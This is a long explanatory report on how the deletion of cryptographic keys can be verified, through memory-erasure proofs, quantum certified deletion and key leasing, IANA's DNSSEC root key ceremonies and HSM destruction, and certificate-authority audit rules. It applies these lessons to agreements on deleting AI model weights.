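A verifier can test what a device has in its memory now by forcing it to store something else. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) developed this idea for cheap sensors. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole writable memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room for anything else.

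Suppose a device has 1,000 bits of memory and hides 10 of them. When the verifier sends 1,000 random bits, the device can store only 990 and has to guess the other 10 when the verifier asks for them. Its chance of success is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. For a device that hid a 256-bit key, the chance would be 1 in 2^256. This holds regardless of the device's computing power.

Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns a short checksum instead. Computing the checksum requires a key taken from the last bits of the random data, so the device can't begin until everything has arrived, by which time it must have stored all the rest. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could compute it as the data arrived and store nothing. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing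 the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method.

A still faster version checks only a random selection of memory blocks. If malicious code occupies m of d blocks and the verifier checks t of them, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − m/d)^t

Perito and Tsudik give an example with 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes, in which 51 blocks are bad and the verifier checks 512. The formula gives about a 99.4% chance of finding a bad block, although the paper prints 99.94%. Checking a sample is useless for keys because a 256-bit key fits in one block, which the same check would find only about one time in ten. Other shortcuts have a similar weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several working protocols and notes that one of them reduces computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory. A verifier looking for a hidden key would need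 a protocol that fills all of the memory.

The result also depends on the verifier knowing how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and remark that software tests can't work in general if somebody has. The owner of an HSM could add a memory chip that the verifier doesn't know about.

The device must also get no help during the test. If it can pass the random data to an accomplice, it can keep its secret and let the accomplice answer. Perito and Tsudik suggest that a verifier could jam a sensor's radio. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues prove that some newer protocols remain secure even when the device has an accomplice, as long as the connection between them is relatively slow. An HSM on a table in front of inspectors would be easy to isolate.

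Even a perfect result applies only to one device at one time. If the operator copied the key to another HSM last year, filling this one with random data does not erase that copy. The method might be more useful before a key exists. Perito and Tsudik designed it mainly to clear a device before installing new software. Inspectors could use it to clear an HSM of hidden code before the operator generates the master key, if they could establish that the hardware was genuine.

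### Why ordinary data can't provide the proof

Even a better protocol of this sort could not establish whether a copy exists elsewhere. Before a deletion test begins, someone who holds a secret on an ordinary computer can copy the computer's entire contents onto a second one and hide it. The holder can then follow the protocol honestly on the first computer, erase the secret and pass. An honest holder would have sent exactly the same messages, so the verifier can't tell whether a copy was made.

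No test based on exchanging ordinary, or classical, information can prove that every copy of a key has been destroyed, however much computing power the verifier has. Broadbent and Islam (2020) give the reason in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, which is that people can copy classical ciphertexts. Dey and Safavi-Naini (2026), in *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model*, likewise describe certified deletion as impossible with classical information alone. Hardware security modules (HSMs) and memory-filling tests avoid this limit only by adding a physical assumption, such as that nobody can open the module's case or that the size of the memory is known, and a verifier who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the proof.

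### Information that can't be copied

Quantum information allows more to be proved because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). A single photon can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two encodings, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring the photon in the basis used to encode it gives the correct value, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original value.

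Broadbent and Islam used this to let the recipient of an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading it. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

1. The sender prepares a series of photons, each with a random bit in a randomly chosen basis. The bits in the computational basis will hide the message, and those in the Hadamard basis will serve as checks.
2. The sender combines the message with the hiding bits and sends the result along with the photons. The recipient doesn't know which photons are which.
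3. To read the message, the recipient needs the decryption key, which includes the list of bases. The recipient measures the hiding photons in the computational basis and undoes the combination.
4. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results. This destroys the hiding bits.
5. The sender compares the results for the check photons with the values that they originally encoded.

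A dishonest recipient might measure every photon in the computational basis, hoping to keep the message, and guess the check results. Each guess has an even chance of being right. With 20 check photons, the recipient would pass about once in a million attempts, and each additional check photon halves the chance. The security proof also covers subtler strategies. Once the recipient has passed the checks, the message stays hidden even if the decryption key becomes public.

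Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had it and its key at the same time can't get at the contents, even if the key turns up later. But classical encryption is like a safe that the holder can duplicate.

Later work has strengthened the guarantee. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) describes the current standard as security in which the message stays hidden after deletion, even from an adversary with unlimited computing power. Breaking the cipher decades later would therefore not reveal the message. The paper also notes that existing schemes in the standard setting are very inefficient, because the encoded data is much larger than the message. This would rule out encoding terabytes of weights but might be tolerable for a 32-byte key.

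*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) shows how a client with only an ordinary computer and an ordinary connection could set up a certified deletion scheme with a server that has a quantum computer. The client can publish the information needed to verify the deletion, so anyone can check it. The construction relies on the difficulty of learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers.

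### From deleting a message to returning a key

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the recipient can either read the message or prove its deletion, but not both. The scheme would not suit the working copy of a master key in an HSM, which must be read to be useful, but it could suit a backup. A custodian who received a backup key as a quantum state could later prove that they had never read it and no longer could. This might also work for custodians who each hold a share of a key. *Linearly Homomorphic Secret Sharing and Multi-Party Computation with Unanimously Verifiable Deletion* (Chen, Ji and Luo, 2026) traces the first secret-sharing scheme with verifiable deletion to 2024. It also reports that nobody has yet made such a scheme publicly verifiable without relying on cryptographic assumptions.

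Secure key leasing comes closer to what a model's operator would need, because the holder can use the key before giving it up. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023) introduced it for the decryption keys of public-key systems. A lessor gives a lessee the key as a quantum state, which the lessee can use to decrypt. If the returned key passes a test, the lessee can no longer decrypt. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) lets the lessee send back an ordinary string of bits as the certificate, instead of a quantum state.

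Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, explain how one piece of such a key works. The lessor creates two ordinary decryption keys, k₀ and k₁, and for some of the pieces prepares a quantum state that combines both:

(|0, k₀⟩ ± |1, k₁⟩) / √2

The lessor records the plus or minus sign and keeps it secret. Anyone sending the lessee a bit encrypts it twice, once for each key. The lessee runs the decryption on the combined state. Both halves give the same answer, so reading it doesn't disturb the state, and the lessee can use the key again.

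To give up the key, the lessee measures the whole state in the Hadamard basis. This yields a bit e and a string s, which the lessee sends to the lessor. The lessor calculates

e ⊕ s·(k₀ ⊕ k₁)

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying and the dot combines two strings into one bit. The result should match the sign that the lessor recorded. The measurement that produces the right answer also destroys the information about k₀ and k₁. Other pieces of the key contain only k₀ or only k₁, and the lessee can't tell which pieces the lessor will check.

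Real equipment makes errors, so the lessor has to tolerate some wrong answers. Xu and Takeuchi show that this tolerance can make the scheme insecure. Suppose the sender protects a one-bit message against errors by repeating it in every position, and the lessor accepts one wrong certificate. The lessee can then keep one piece of the key, make up the certificate for that piece, and return everything else correctly. The lessee passes the test and can still read any new message with the piece it kept.

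They avoid this by choosing an error-correcting code that spreads the message more carefully. If R is the ratio of message length to encoded length, f the fraction of positions that serve as checks and δ the fraction of wrong answers that the lessor accepts, their condition for security on long messages is

(1 − f)(1 − h(δ)) > 1 − R

together with R > f. Here h is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises from 0 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to one half. With R = ½ and f = ¼, for example, the lessor could accept up to about 6% wrong answers. The code must also correct enough errors for the lessee to decrypt reliably.

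Even a perfect version of key leasing would not prove that a developer had deleted a model. The guarantee covers only messages that the lessee receives after returning the key. A developer who already had the encrypted weights could decrypt them during the lease, save the plaintext and then return the key honestly. The lessor knows k₀ and k₁, so it could also decrypt the weights. A rival government could therefore hardly be the lessor unless it had no access to the ciphertext.

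Certified deletion has a similar difficulty. It lets a recipient prove to the sender that it has deleted the data it was sent, but a developer produces its weights on its own chips, as ordinary data that it can copy before any quantum protocol begins.

### What laboratories have done so far

*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) traces the theory back to a scheme for revocable encryption that Unruh published in 2013. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports the first experiment, in which Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi sent single photons across a laboratory setup and measured how accurately a recipient could either read or delete the information. They encoded the information in the twist of the light and tested photons with 2, 4 and 8 possible values. The error rate has to stay below a threshold, or a dishonest recipient might learn part of the message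 while appearing to delete it.

| Possible values per photon | Measured error rate | Highest tolerable error rate | Message bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

All three versions were well within their limits. At 0.84 bits per photon, a 256-bit key would need about 305 message photons, plus check photons and the extra margin that a short message requires. The setup detected about 1,000 photons a second, so the amount of data would not be the main obstacle.

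Storing the photons is much harder. Hufnagel and colleagues had no quantum memory, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived. They suggest that a sender could repeatedly transmit a fresh encryption key, with the recipient proving the deletion of each one until one was needed. A backup key for a model would instead have to survive for months or years. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), a review, reaches a similar conclusion about a related technique, unclonable encryption. The equipment should resemble that for quantum key distribution, which companies already sell, unless someone needs to store the ciphertext.

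Distrustful parties would also have to check the memory. Physicists have certified the storage of one qubit for 35 milliseconds in a trapped-ion processor without trusting any part of the equipment. They were testing the certification method rather than trying to maximize storage time, but a usable key would require storing many qubits for far longer.

Key leasing is even more demanding, because the lessee has to run a decryption algorithm on a quantum state without disturbing it. According to Xu and Takeuchi, errors in the lessor's quantum computer and in the communication channel hinder practical use. Some designs replace the quantum channel with an ordinary one, but they require the lessor to perform calculations that would be hard for current experiments. Xu and Takeuchi's work is itself theoretical. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published demonstration of key leasing, and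 no experiment on certified deletion since the one from 2023.

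## How are keys created and destroyed at the DNSSEC root?

No practical test can show that every copy of a key is gone, so an operator who wants to convince outsiders can do little more than let them watch. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) has created, used and destroyed keys in front of witnesses since 2010. IANA is a function of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system.

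### What the key does

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a resolver, a computer that looks up names for its users, can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the directory of top-level domains such as .org, and the operator of each level signs the keys of the level below. Guðmundsson's *It’s Hard To Change The Keys To The Internet* describes the key at the start of the chain, usually called the root key-signing key (KSK), as a 2048-bit RSA "trust anchor". IANA uses the private half of the KSK to sign the zone-signing keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the root zone from day to day. Resolvers worldwide store the public half, so a thief with the private half could forge answers that they would accept.

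IANA normally needs the private key only four times a year. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends IANA a file with nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in a quarter. IANA signs all nine in one session. For the rest of the quarter, the private key stays in HSMs inside a safe.

### Who has to be in the room

IANA keeps the KSK at two sites, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other in El Segundo, California. Each site has a ceremony room, and behind it a cage with two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs and the encrypted backups of the key. The credentials safe holds deposit boxes, which contain the smart cards that activate the HSMs. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to all this among several groups of people:

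| Role | Number of people | What each person holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site | The guard key, one of two keys needed to open any deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per site | No keys, but the administrator can't enter the ceremony room without one |
| Safe controller | 4 per site | The combination to one of the two safes |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site | The other key to a single deposit box |
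| Recovery key share holder | 7 in total | One share of the key that encrypts the backups |

The crypto officers and share holders come from the internet's technical community and are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. A crypto officer takes home only a metal key, because the smart cards never leave the site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), a later edition, still requires an internal witness to accompany the administrator.

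Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of a site's seven crypto officers must take part to activate an HSM and must stay while it is active. The PIN for the smart cards, "11223344", is printed in the policy, so the protection comes entirely from controlling the cards. IANA would need five of the seven recovery shares to rebuild the storage master key, which encrypts the backups. The share holders keep the shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and must prove once a year that they still have them.

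A ceremony to sign with a KSK or delete one requires at least nine people. Using the key secretly, without forcing a lock, would require the cooperation of at least seven: the administrator, an internal witness, a controller for each safe and three crypto officers.

This separation is weaker in an emergency. The procedure includes steps for forcing open a safe whose combination is lost, or a deposit box whose key is missing. No contract obliges the crypto officers to turn up. If they can't travel, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows them to send their metal keys to IANA in tamper-evident packaging. If neither site is accessible, IANA would film itself generating a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere. IANA's staff could therefore reach the key without outsiders, and the rules mainly ensure that somebody would notice if they did.

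### From the safe to the signature

The public can follow a ceremony from start to finish. IANA publishes a draft script in advance, admits a small number of observers and broadcasts the event live, as it explained before a session in November 2025 in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). A signing ceremony runs roughly as follows:

1. The safe controllers open the safes, and the participants take out an HSM and the crypto officers' cards, which are in sealed, tamper-evident bags.
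2. Three crypto officers use their cards to activate the HSM.
3. The administrator loads Verisign's file. A Verisign representative reads out its hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or software checks that it follows from the previous file.
4. The HSM signs the keys, and the administrator copies the result to a portable drive for Verisign.
5. The participants deactivate the HSM, seal everything in signed bags and return the bags to the safes.

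The internal witnesses and the external witnesses both attest that the ceremony followed the procedure. The external witnesses have no affiliation with ICANN and may include an auditor. The audit policy on IANA's *Policies and Procedures* page requires that every use of the private key remain traceable to the person responsible.

IANA then publishes the evidence. For a ceremony in April 2026, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists footage from three cameras, the script with the participants' annotations, and logs from the HSM and the computer connected to it. It also includes a copy of that computer's operating system with a hash, so outsiders can examine the software IANA used.

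Deleting a KSK takes six steps in the 2022 procedure. The participants activate the HSM, delete the key and check that the HSM no longer lists it. If necessary, they make new backups that contain only the current keys. They then destroy every backup that contains the old key and deactivate the HSM.

IANA has to find and destroy each backup of an old KSK because one storage master key protects the backups of every KSK. Destroying that key would make the old KSK's backups unreadable, but IANA would also lose the backups of the current KSK. The operators of a scheme for AI models could avoid having to find every backup by giving each model its own master key.

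### The life of KSK-2010

IANA generated its first KSK, now known as KSK-2010, in Culpeper on 16 June 2010. On 12 July, it opened the second site and imported the key there, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 2* (2010). The key began signing on 15 July.

Under the 2022 procedure, a new KSK ends up in four HSMs and on four backups. The participants generate the key in one HSM and read out its fingerprint, a hash that witnesses can use to recognise the key later. They restore the key onto the other HSM at that site and make two backups for each of the two sites. The second site then loads the key into its own two HSMs.

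Couriers carry the backups between sites in tamper-evident bags. If they lose the chain of custody for even one backup, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. Abandoning a key at that stage causes little disruption, because no resolver relies on it yet. The parties to an AI agreement could adopt the same rule and settle any doubts about a master key's custody before they encrypt anything with it.

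IANA planned to replace KSK-2010 in October 2017 but postponed the change for a year. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that resolvers were sending confusing reports, some suggesting that they held only the old key. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, KSK-2017 took over on 11 October 2018, and IANA revoked KSK-2010 on 11 January 2019 and removed it from the root zone on 22 March. The revocation signalled resolvers to stop trusting the old key.

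Before IANA could delete the private key, people on a public mailing list discussed keeping it. They had in mind a resolver that had been offline for years and knew only the old key. Someone might one day devise a way to use KSK-2010 to bring it up to date. Prangnell (2019), in *Retention of the 2010 KSK*, announced that IANA would go ahead with the deletion, and gave five reasons:

- IANA had already revoked the key.
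- The root zone no longer included it.
- Nobody had given a strong indication of how they would use it.
- Any future method would probably rely on software that already knew KSK-2017.
- IANA's rollover plan and its practice statement both prescribed the deletion.

The last reason may be the most useful for an AI agreement. A model would be worth far more to its owner than a revoked KSK was to anyone, so requests for a delay would be more serious. IANA could point to a commitment it had published before anyone asked for an exception.

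IANA's ceremony records support both deletions. *Root KSK Ceremony 37* (2019) lists the deletion of KSK-2010 as an objective of the 16 May session in Culpeper and marks the session as completed. *Root KSK Ceremony 38* (2019) does the same for the 14 August session in El Segundo, and also provides the annotated script and the HSM's log, where anyone can look for the deletion itself. *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of all the sessions, has "KSK Delete" beside both.

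For the 90 days between the two ceremonies, the key was gone from Culpeper but still existed in El Segundo. The gap was harmless for a revoked signing key, and IANA's procedure allows it. In an agreement between rivals, the same gap would give the owner three months to change its mind, unless witnesses guarded the second site.

A surviving copy of KSK-2010 might still have some use. Wessels and Arends found that, in July 2026, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors still listed the key, seven years after its revocation. Any that still trusted it would accept a forgery signed with it. Deletion doesn't protect them permanently, because KSK-2010 is an RSA key, and a large quantum computer could compute its private half from its public half. IANA's policy requires a KSK to resist attack only for the five years that IANA expects to use it.

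### An old HSM under a press

The machine that held a key remains after the key is deleted. The batteries in IANA's first four HSMs had an estimated life of five to ten years, so in 2015 IANA introduced four replacements. It zeroized the old ones in August and October 2016, according to its list of ceremonies, and put them back in the safes.

In February 2018, Hoffman (2018), in *Destroying HSMs*, told a mailing list for DNS operators that ICANN planned to physically destroy two hardware security modules (HSMs). Davies (2018), writing for IANA in the same thread, called this "essentially an exercise in security theatre" because the HSMs were already empty. Bush (2018) replied that such trust in the manufacturer was out of date, and proposed taking a rotary tool to the chips that had held the master keys. Davies is right if zeroization erased the keys, but outsiders can't see whether it did.

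The crypto officers wondered whether testing the old HSMs' tamper defences would be more useful than scrapping them. ICANN agreed to destroy only one on 7 February and to discuss testing the other three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 32* (2018) accordingly calls the event a "destruction test". It was the first destruction at a root signing ceremony, according to LACNIC's *A Ceremony Unlike Others*.

APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018) reports that ICANN ruled out a metal shredder for the test because it might have filled a small, crowded room with toxic dust. ICANN instead hired a hard disk destruction company, whose machine drove a rod into the HSM's cryptographic module with a force of 12,000 pounds. The device would never work again, but the rod had hit only a small area and left the cores of some chips mostly intact. APNIC concluded that the method did not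 guarantee that the information inside was destroyed. IANA seems to have agreed, since the same HSM was listed for destruction again at the August 2019 ceremony, which produced a certificate for its "critical component destruction".

Duero (2018), in *Destroying HSMs*, explained that, for safety, only the administrator, an internal witness and the contractor would carry out the destruction, and that the broken parts would go back to ICANN in a bag. A rival government could hardly accept that arrangement for an HSM that held a model's encryption key if some chips in the bag were intact.

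### The destructions of 2026

IANA has since retired three generations of HSMs, and the fourth is due to be retired in 2027. The table combines IANA's list of ceremonies with the records of the 2026 sessions and ICANN's schedule for 2027.

| HSMs | Brought into use | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, Culpeper | June 2010 | May 2019 |
| 1 and 2, El Segundo | July 2010 | August 2019 (first attempt on HSM 1 in February 2018) |
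| 3 and 4, Culpeper | April 2015 | November 2019 and May 2022 |
| 3 and 4, El Segundo | August 2015 | August 2022 |
| 5 and 6, Culpeper | May 2019 and October 2021 | April 2026 |
| 5 and 6, El Segundo | August 2019 and February 2022 | August 2026 |
| 7 and 8, Culpeper | November 2023 | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 |
| 7 and 8, El Segundo | February 2023 and February 2024 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |

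Because IANA copied the contents of its first HSMs onto their replacements, at least eight HSMs must have held KSK-2010 at some time. To account for that key, a verifier would have had to track all of these HSMs and the backups.

The two destructions of 2026 left slightly different records. HSMs 5E and 6E were on the agenda in Culpeper on 30 April. IANA's page lists a separate certificate for each, with file names dated 1 May, the day after the ceremony. The page gives no location for the destruction and no names of witnesses. The participants may have destroyed the parts at the ceremony and completed the paperwork the next day, or a contractor may have destroyed them later, possibly elsewhere. The second case would matter to a verifier because somebody would have had custody of the parts overnight. The certificates and the annotated script may show which happened.

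The HSMs in El Segundo, 5W and 6W, were due for destruction on 12 August. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), a copy of IANA's record hosted on another website, lists one certificate for both HSMs, and the certificate's file name has no date. The ceremony's date and location match those in the notice that Foley, IANA's cryptographic key manager, had sent.

None of this destroyed a key. KSK-2017 was still in use, and the participants in Culpeper signed with HSM 7E on the day HSMs 5E and 6E were due to be destroyed.

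### Keys that are waiting for destruction

IANA generated its next key, KSK-2023, in Culpeper on 27 April 2023 and took it to El Segundo in July. Also in April, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs would stop making them without offering a successor. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that a Keyper can't export a private key to another manufacturer's HSM. This restriction makes copies easier to count, but it also meant that IANA couldn't move KSK-2023 to a replacement HSM. IANA abandoned the key before using it to sign the root zone.

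The DNSSEC root's operator could start again with a new key in a new product. The operator of an encrypted model would first have to rewrap the model's data keys, and to delete the model later, it would have to destroy the master key in both the discontinued product and the new one.

The replacement, a Thales Luna HSM, is certified to a lower security level: level 3 of FIPS 140-3, whereas the Keyper met level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2. ICANN considers the main loss to be active tamper monitoring, which can erase the keys when somebody attacks the case, even while the HSM is switched off. ICANN accepts this loss because it would respond the same way to any break-in at its sites. That reasoning suits an operator worried about burglars, but if the operator is itself under suspicion, others might not learn of a break-in, so automatic erasure matters more.

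IANA generated KSK-2024 in the new HSMs on 26 April 2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) mentions two HSMs and four backup HSMs, which replace the smart cards that used to hold backups. In July, two of the backup HSMs went to El Segundo with the key, and IANA introduced two more working HSMs there, bringing the total to eight devices (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 54*, 2024). IANA added another backup HSM in February 2026 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 60*, 2026), so a verifier relying on the original list of devices would be out of date.

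The key change took place as planned. IANA reports that KSK-2024 has signed the root zone since 11 October 2026 and that KSK-2017 no longer does. At the August ceremony, IANA had prepared signatures both for going ahead and for backing out. Its procedure allows it to reverse a key change until it revokes the old key, so KSK-2017 remains a valid trust anchor for now. IANA expects to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

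ICANN plans to destroy KSK-2017, KSK-2023 and the remaining Keyper HSMs in the second quarter of 2027 in Culpeper and in the third quarter in El Segundo. By then KSK-2023 will have existed for about four years without ever being used as the root's key-signing key. IANA's table lists it as "abandoned", which means only that nobody will use it, not that it has been destroyed.

IANA could destroy keys more thoroughly in 2027 than it did in 2019. KSK-2017 and KSK-2023 are the last keys in the Keyper system, so once they are destroyed, IANA will no longer need the storage master key that protects their backups. If it destroys that key's recovery shares as well as the HSMs, any backup card it has overlooked will become unreadable. ICANN's schedule lists only the KSKs and the HSMs, but IANA's policy forbids archiving the storage master key, so IANA will presumably destroy the shares too.

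### What witnesses can confirm

Witnesses to a deletion can confirm that the participants followed the script on the listed devices, because they see the commands and the serial numbers on the HSMs and bags. Since they can't see the key disappear, the administrator queries the HSM to check whether the key is still there, and the witnesses have to trust the manufacturer's firmware to report this correctly.

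Outside observers also depend on IANA's list of copies. They can compare it with the recordings, because the policy requires IANA to make backups at the ceremony where it generates a key. IANA held 38 ceremonies from the creation of KSK-2010 to its final deletion more than nine years later. Anyone who first took an interest in 2019 would have had to rely on records of the earlier ceremonies. There is no broadcast in the months between ceremonies, so the evidence for those periods consists of sealed bags and IANA's own access logs.

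If someone had used an HSM in an unrecorded session to make an extra backup, that copy would not be on the list. The participants in 2019 could have deleted every listed copy correctly, and the recordings would look the same as if the extra copy had never existed. The HSM's log might reveal the extra session, and ICANN included usage logs among its criteria when it chose the new HSMs. But a verifier who distrusts the firmware has little reason to trust the log.

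Difficult circumstances can also reduce the number of witnesses in the room. When IANA destroyed HSMs 3 and 4 in El Segundo in August 2022, in-person participation was minimal because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 46* (2022). People watching from home could follow the script, but they couldn't pick up a bag to inspect its seal or ask to see the inside of a case.

These weaknesses matter less to IANA than they would to an AI agreement, because IANA has no obvious reason to keep an old KSK. Both of IANA's sites are in the United States, and a foreign government might suspect that American authorities could enter either one. Such a government would need its own people at the ceremony that created a model's master key and at every later session, because the last ceremony can destroy only the copies already on the list.

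## What do certificate authority audits require before a key counts as destroyed?

IANA manages a single set of keys and has little reason to cheat. Most of the web's security depends instead on dozens of competing companies that sell certificates and sometimes break the rules. Browser makers have to rely on these companies but trust few of their claims, so they require outside audits. The auditors have had to work out what a company must do before it can claim to have destroyed a key.

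### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser receives a public key and must check that it belongs to the bank. A certificate authority (CA) checks who controls the site and signs a certificate, a short file that ties the site's name to its public key. A thief who had the CA's private key could sign a certificate in the bank's name, and browsers would accept a fake site as genuine. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) explains that the trustworthiness of every certificate a CA issues depends on how well the CA protects its private key.

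Each browser maker keeps a list of the CAs it trusts, called a root store. A root CA on the list normally uses its key to certify subordinate CAs, also called intermediate or issuing CAs, which then sign certificates for customers. Other organisations run some of these subordinates. A CA can revoke a certificate before it expires by announcing that software should stop accepting it. CAs back up their signing keys in case hardware fails, so a CA's key usually exists in several places, as IANA's does.

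### What the WebTrust criteria cover

CPA Canada, the professional body for Canadian accountants, publishes the criteria that WebTrust auditors apply to CAs. In version 2.1, published in September 2017, it split an older criterion in two, making key destruction a separate criterion, 4.6. It also clarified that this criterion covers all copies of a key, whatever purpose the CA made them for, and added examples of controls for a formal destruction ceremony.

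Criterion 4.6 expects a CA to destroy all copies and fragments of a key at the end of the key's life. For a destruction ceremony, the CA should follow a script that includes:

- the devices and other materials that hold copies of the key, listed by serial number
- the steps for each item, such as zeroizing an HSM, physically destroying it, or deleting encrypted files that contain the key or part of it
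- a sign-off by the participants and independent witnesses
- a note of any departure from the script

Deleting an encrypted file is the weakest of these steps because earlier copies may survive. The controls are "illustrative", so a CA can meet the criterion in other ways if its auditor agrees. That flexibility suits an industry with many different products, but two rival governments would probably want to agree on the exact steps in advance.

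Other criteria help an auditor check that the destruction script lists every copy of the key. Criterion 4.1 covers key creation, which a CA should carry out from a detailed script in front of an independent witness. The 2017 revision added criteria 4.10 on transporting keys and 4.11 on migrating them. An auditor who has applied these criteria can compare the devices in the destruction script with the records of where the key was created and where it went.

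Version 2.2, from May 2019, made only minor changes to match an international standard. It applied to audit periods that began on or after 1 June 2019, and so to the destructions described below. CPA Canada has since issued at least two revisions, 2.2.1 and 2.2.2. Anyone borrowing the criteria for an AI agreement should start from the latest text.

### Certificates that could cancel their own revocation

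In July 2020 many certificate authorities (CAs) learned that they might have to destroy keys they were still using. Sleevi (2020), in *The curious case of the Dangerous Delegated Responder Cert*, told a Mozilla mailing list that about 293 certificates contained a dangerous mistake, and he opened incident reports against 14 CAs. Sleevi represented Google Chrome in the industry's standards forum but wrote largely in a personal capacity.

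The mistake concerned the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which software uses to check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. A server replies with a signed message such as "good" or "revoked". The CA can sign these messages itself or authorize another key to do so by issuing it a certificate marked for OCSP signing. Many CAs had put the same mark on their subordinate CAs' certificates. Pedro Fuentes, replying for the Swiss CA WISeKey, said his company had thought the mark only limited the kinds of certificate a subordinate could issue. But under the OCSP standard, it also allowed the subordinate to sign status messages for every certificate from the same parent, including the subordinate's own.

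A subordinate could therefore escape revocation:

1. The parent CA revokes the subordinate's certificate.
2. Whoever holds the subordinate's private key signs a message saying that the certificate is still good.
3. A browser or other program sees the mark on the certificate and accepts the message.

The holder could also sign status messages showing that other subordinates the parent had revoked were still valid. Some of the keys were outside the parent's control. DigiCert, for example, had issued one of the certificates to Microsoft, which ran the subordinate CA itself and could have signed status messages for any certificate that one of DigiCert's roots had issued directly.

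Sleevi therefore argued that revocation was not enough and that the CAs should also destroy the private keys and provide witnessed reports. CAs had already revoked more than a third of the certificates, but he knew of no report showing that anyone had destroyed a key. The parties to an AI agreement would face a similar choice between suspending a model and deleting it.

Programs responded differently to such a message. Paul van Brouwershaven, another participant, built a test in which one subordinate falsely reported that its sibling's certificate had been revoked. A Windows tool rejected the message, but a macOS checking tool and the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL accepted it. Firefox was not vulnerable, because it rejected status messages signed by any CA other than the certificate's issuer and because Mozilla distributed its own list of revoked subordinates.

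Industry rules required a certificate for OCSP signing to include an extension telling software not to check whether the certificate itself had been revoked. The faulty certificates formally violated the rules because they lacked this extension. Issuing new certificates with the extension would have made things worse. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert warned other CAs not to do so, because the new certificates would comply with the rule but be effectively impossible to revoke.

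### The case against destroying the keys

Fuentes accepted that the mistake was dangerous where an outside company held the key. But WISeKey ran both the root and the three affected subordinates. It could already sign status messages with the root's authority, so a subordinate's key gave it no new power. Fuentes wrote that WISeKey had far easier ways to cheat if it had wanted to.

Sleevi replied that outsiders couldn't tell whether WISeKey was behaving properly. Once a CA revokes a subordinate, browser makers tend to stop checking the subordinate's audits and the certificates it issues, because they assume its key is harmless. A usable key would then go unmonitored. He wanted the CA to be able to show that misuse was impossible, instead of asking others to trust that it wouldn't happen.

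Peter Bowen, who had helped to run a publicly trusted CA, proposed using audits instead. The keys were already in certified HSMs, as the rules required for any CA key. A CA could replace the faulty certificates but keep the keys, and an auditor could report each year that nobody had used them to sign status messages. Bowen thought auditors might also be able to vouch for earlier years from their working papers, for instance if a CA had only ever used a key in scripted ceremonies. He agreed that revocation alone did not solve the problem and arguably made it worse.

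Some auditors would not have had the complete signing records this plan needed. As Sleevi pointed out, the industry's rules did not require CAs to log every message that an HSM signed. Browser makers would also have had to read the audit reports for as long as each key existed. If a key was misused anyway, they would have had to remove the entire root, causing the disruption that everybody had hoped to avoid. An AI agreement that relied on auditing a master key would need a log of every time the HSM unwrapped a data key, starting with the first use.

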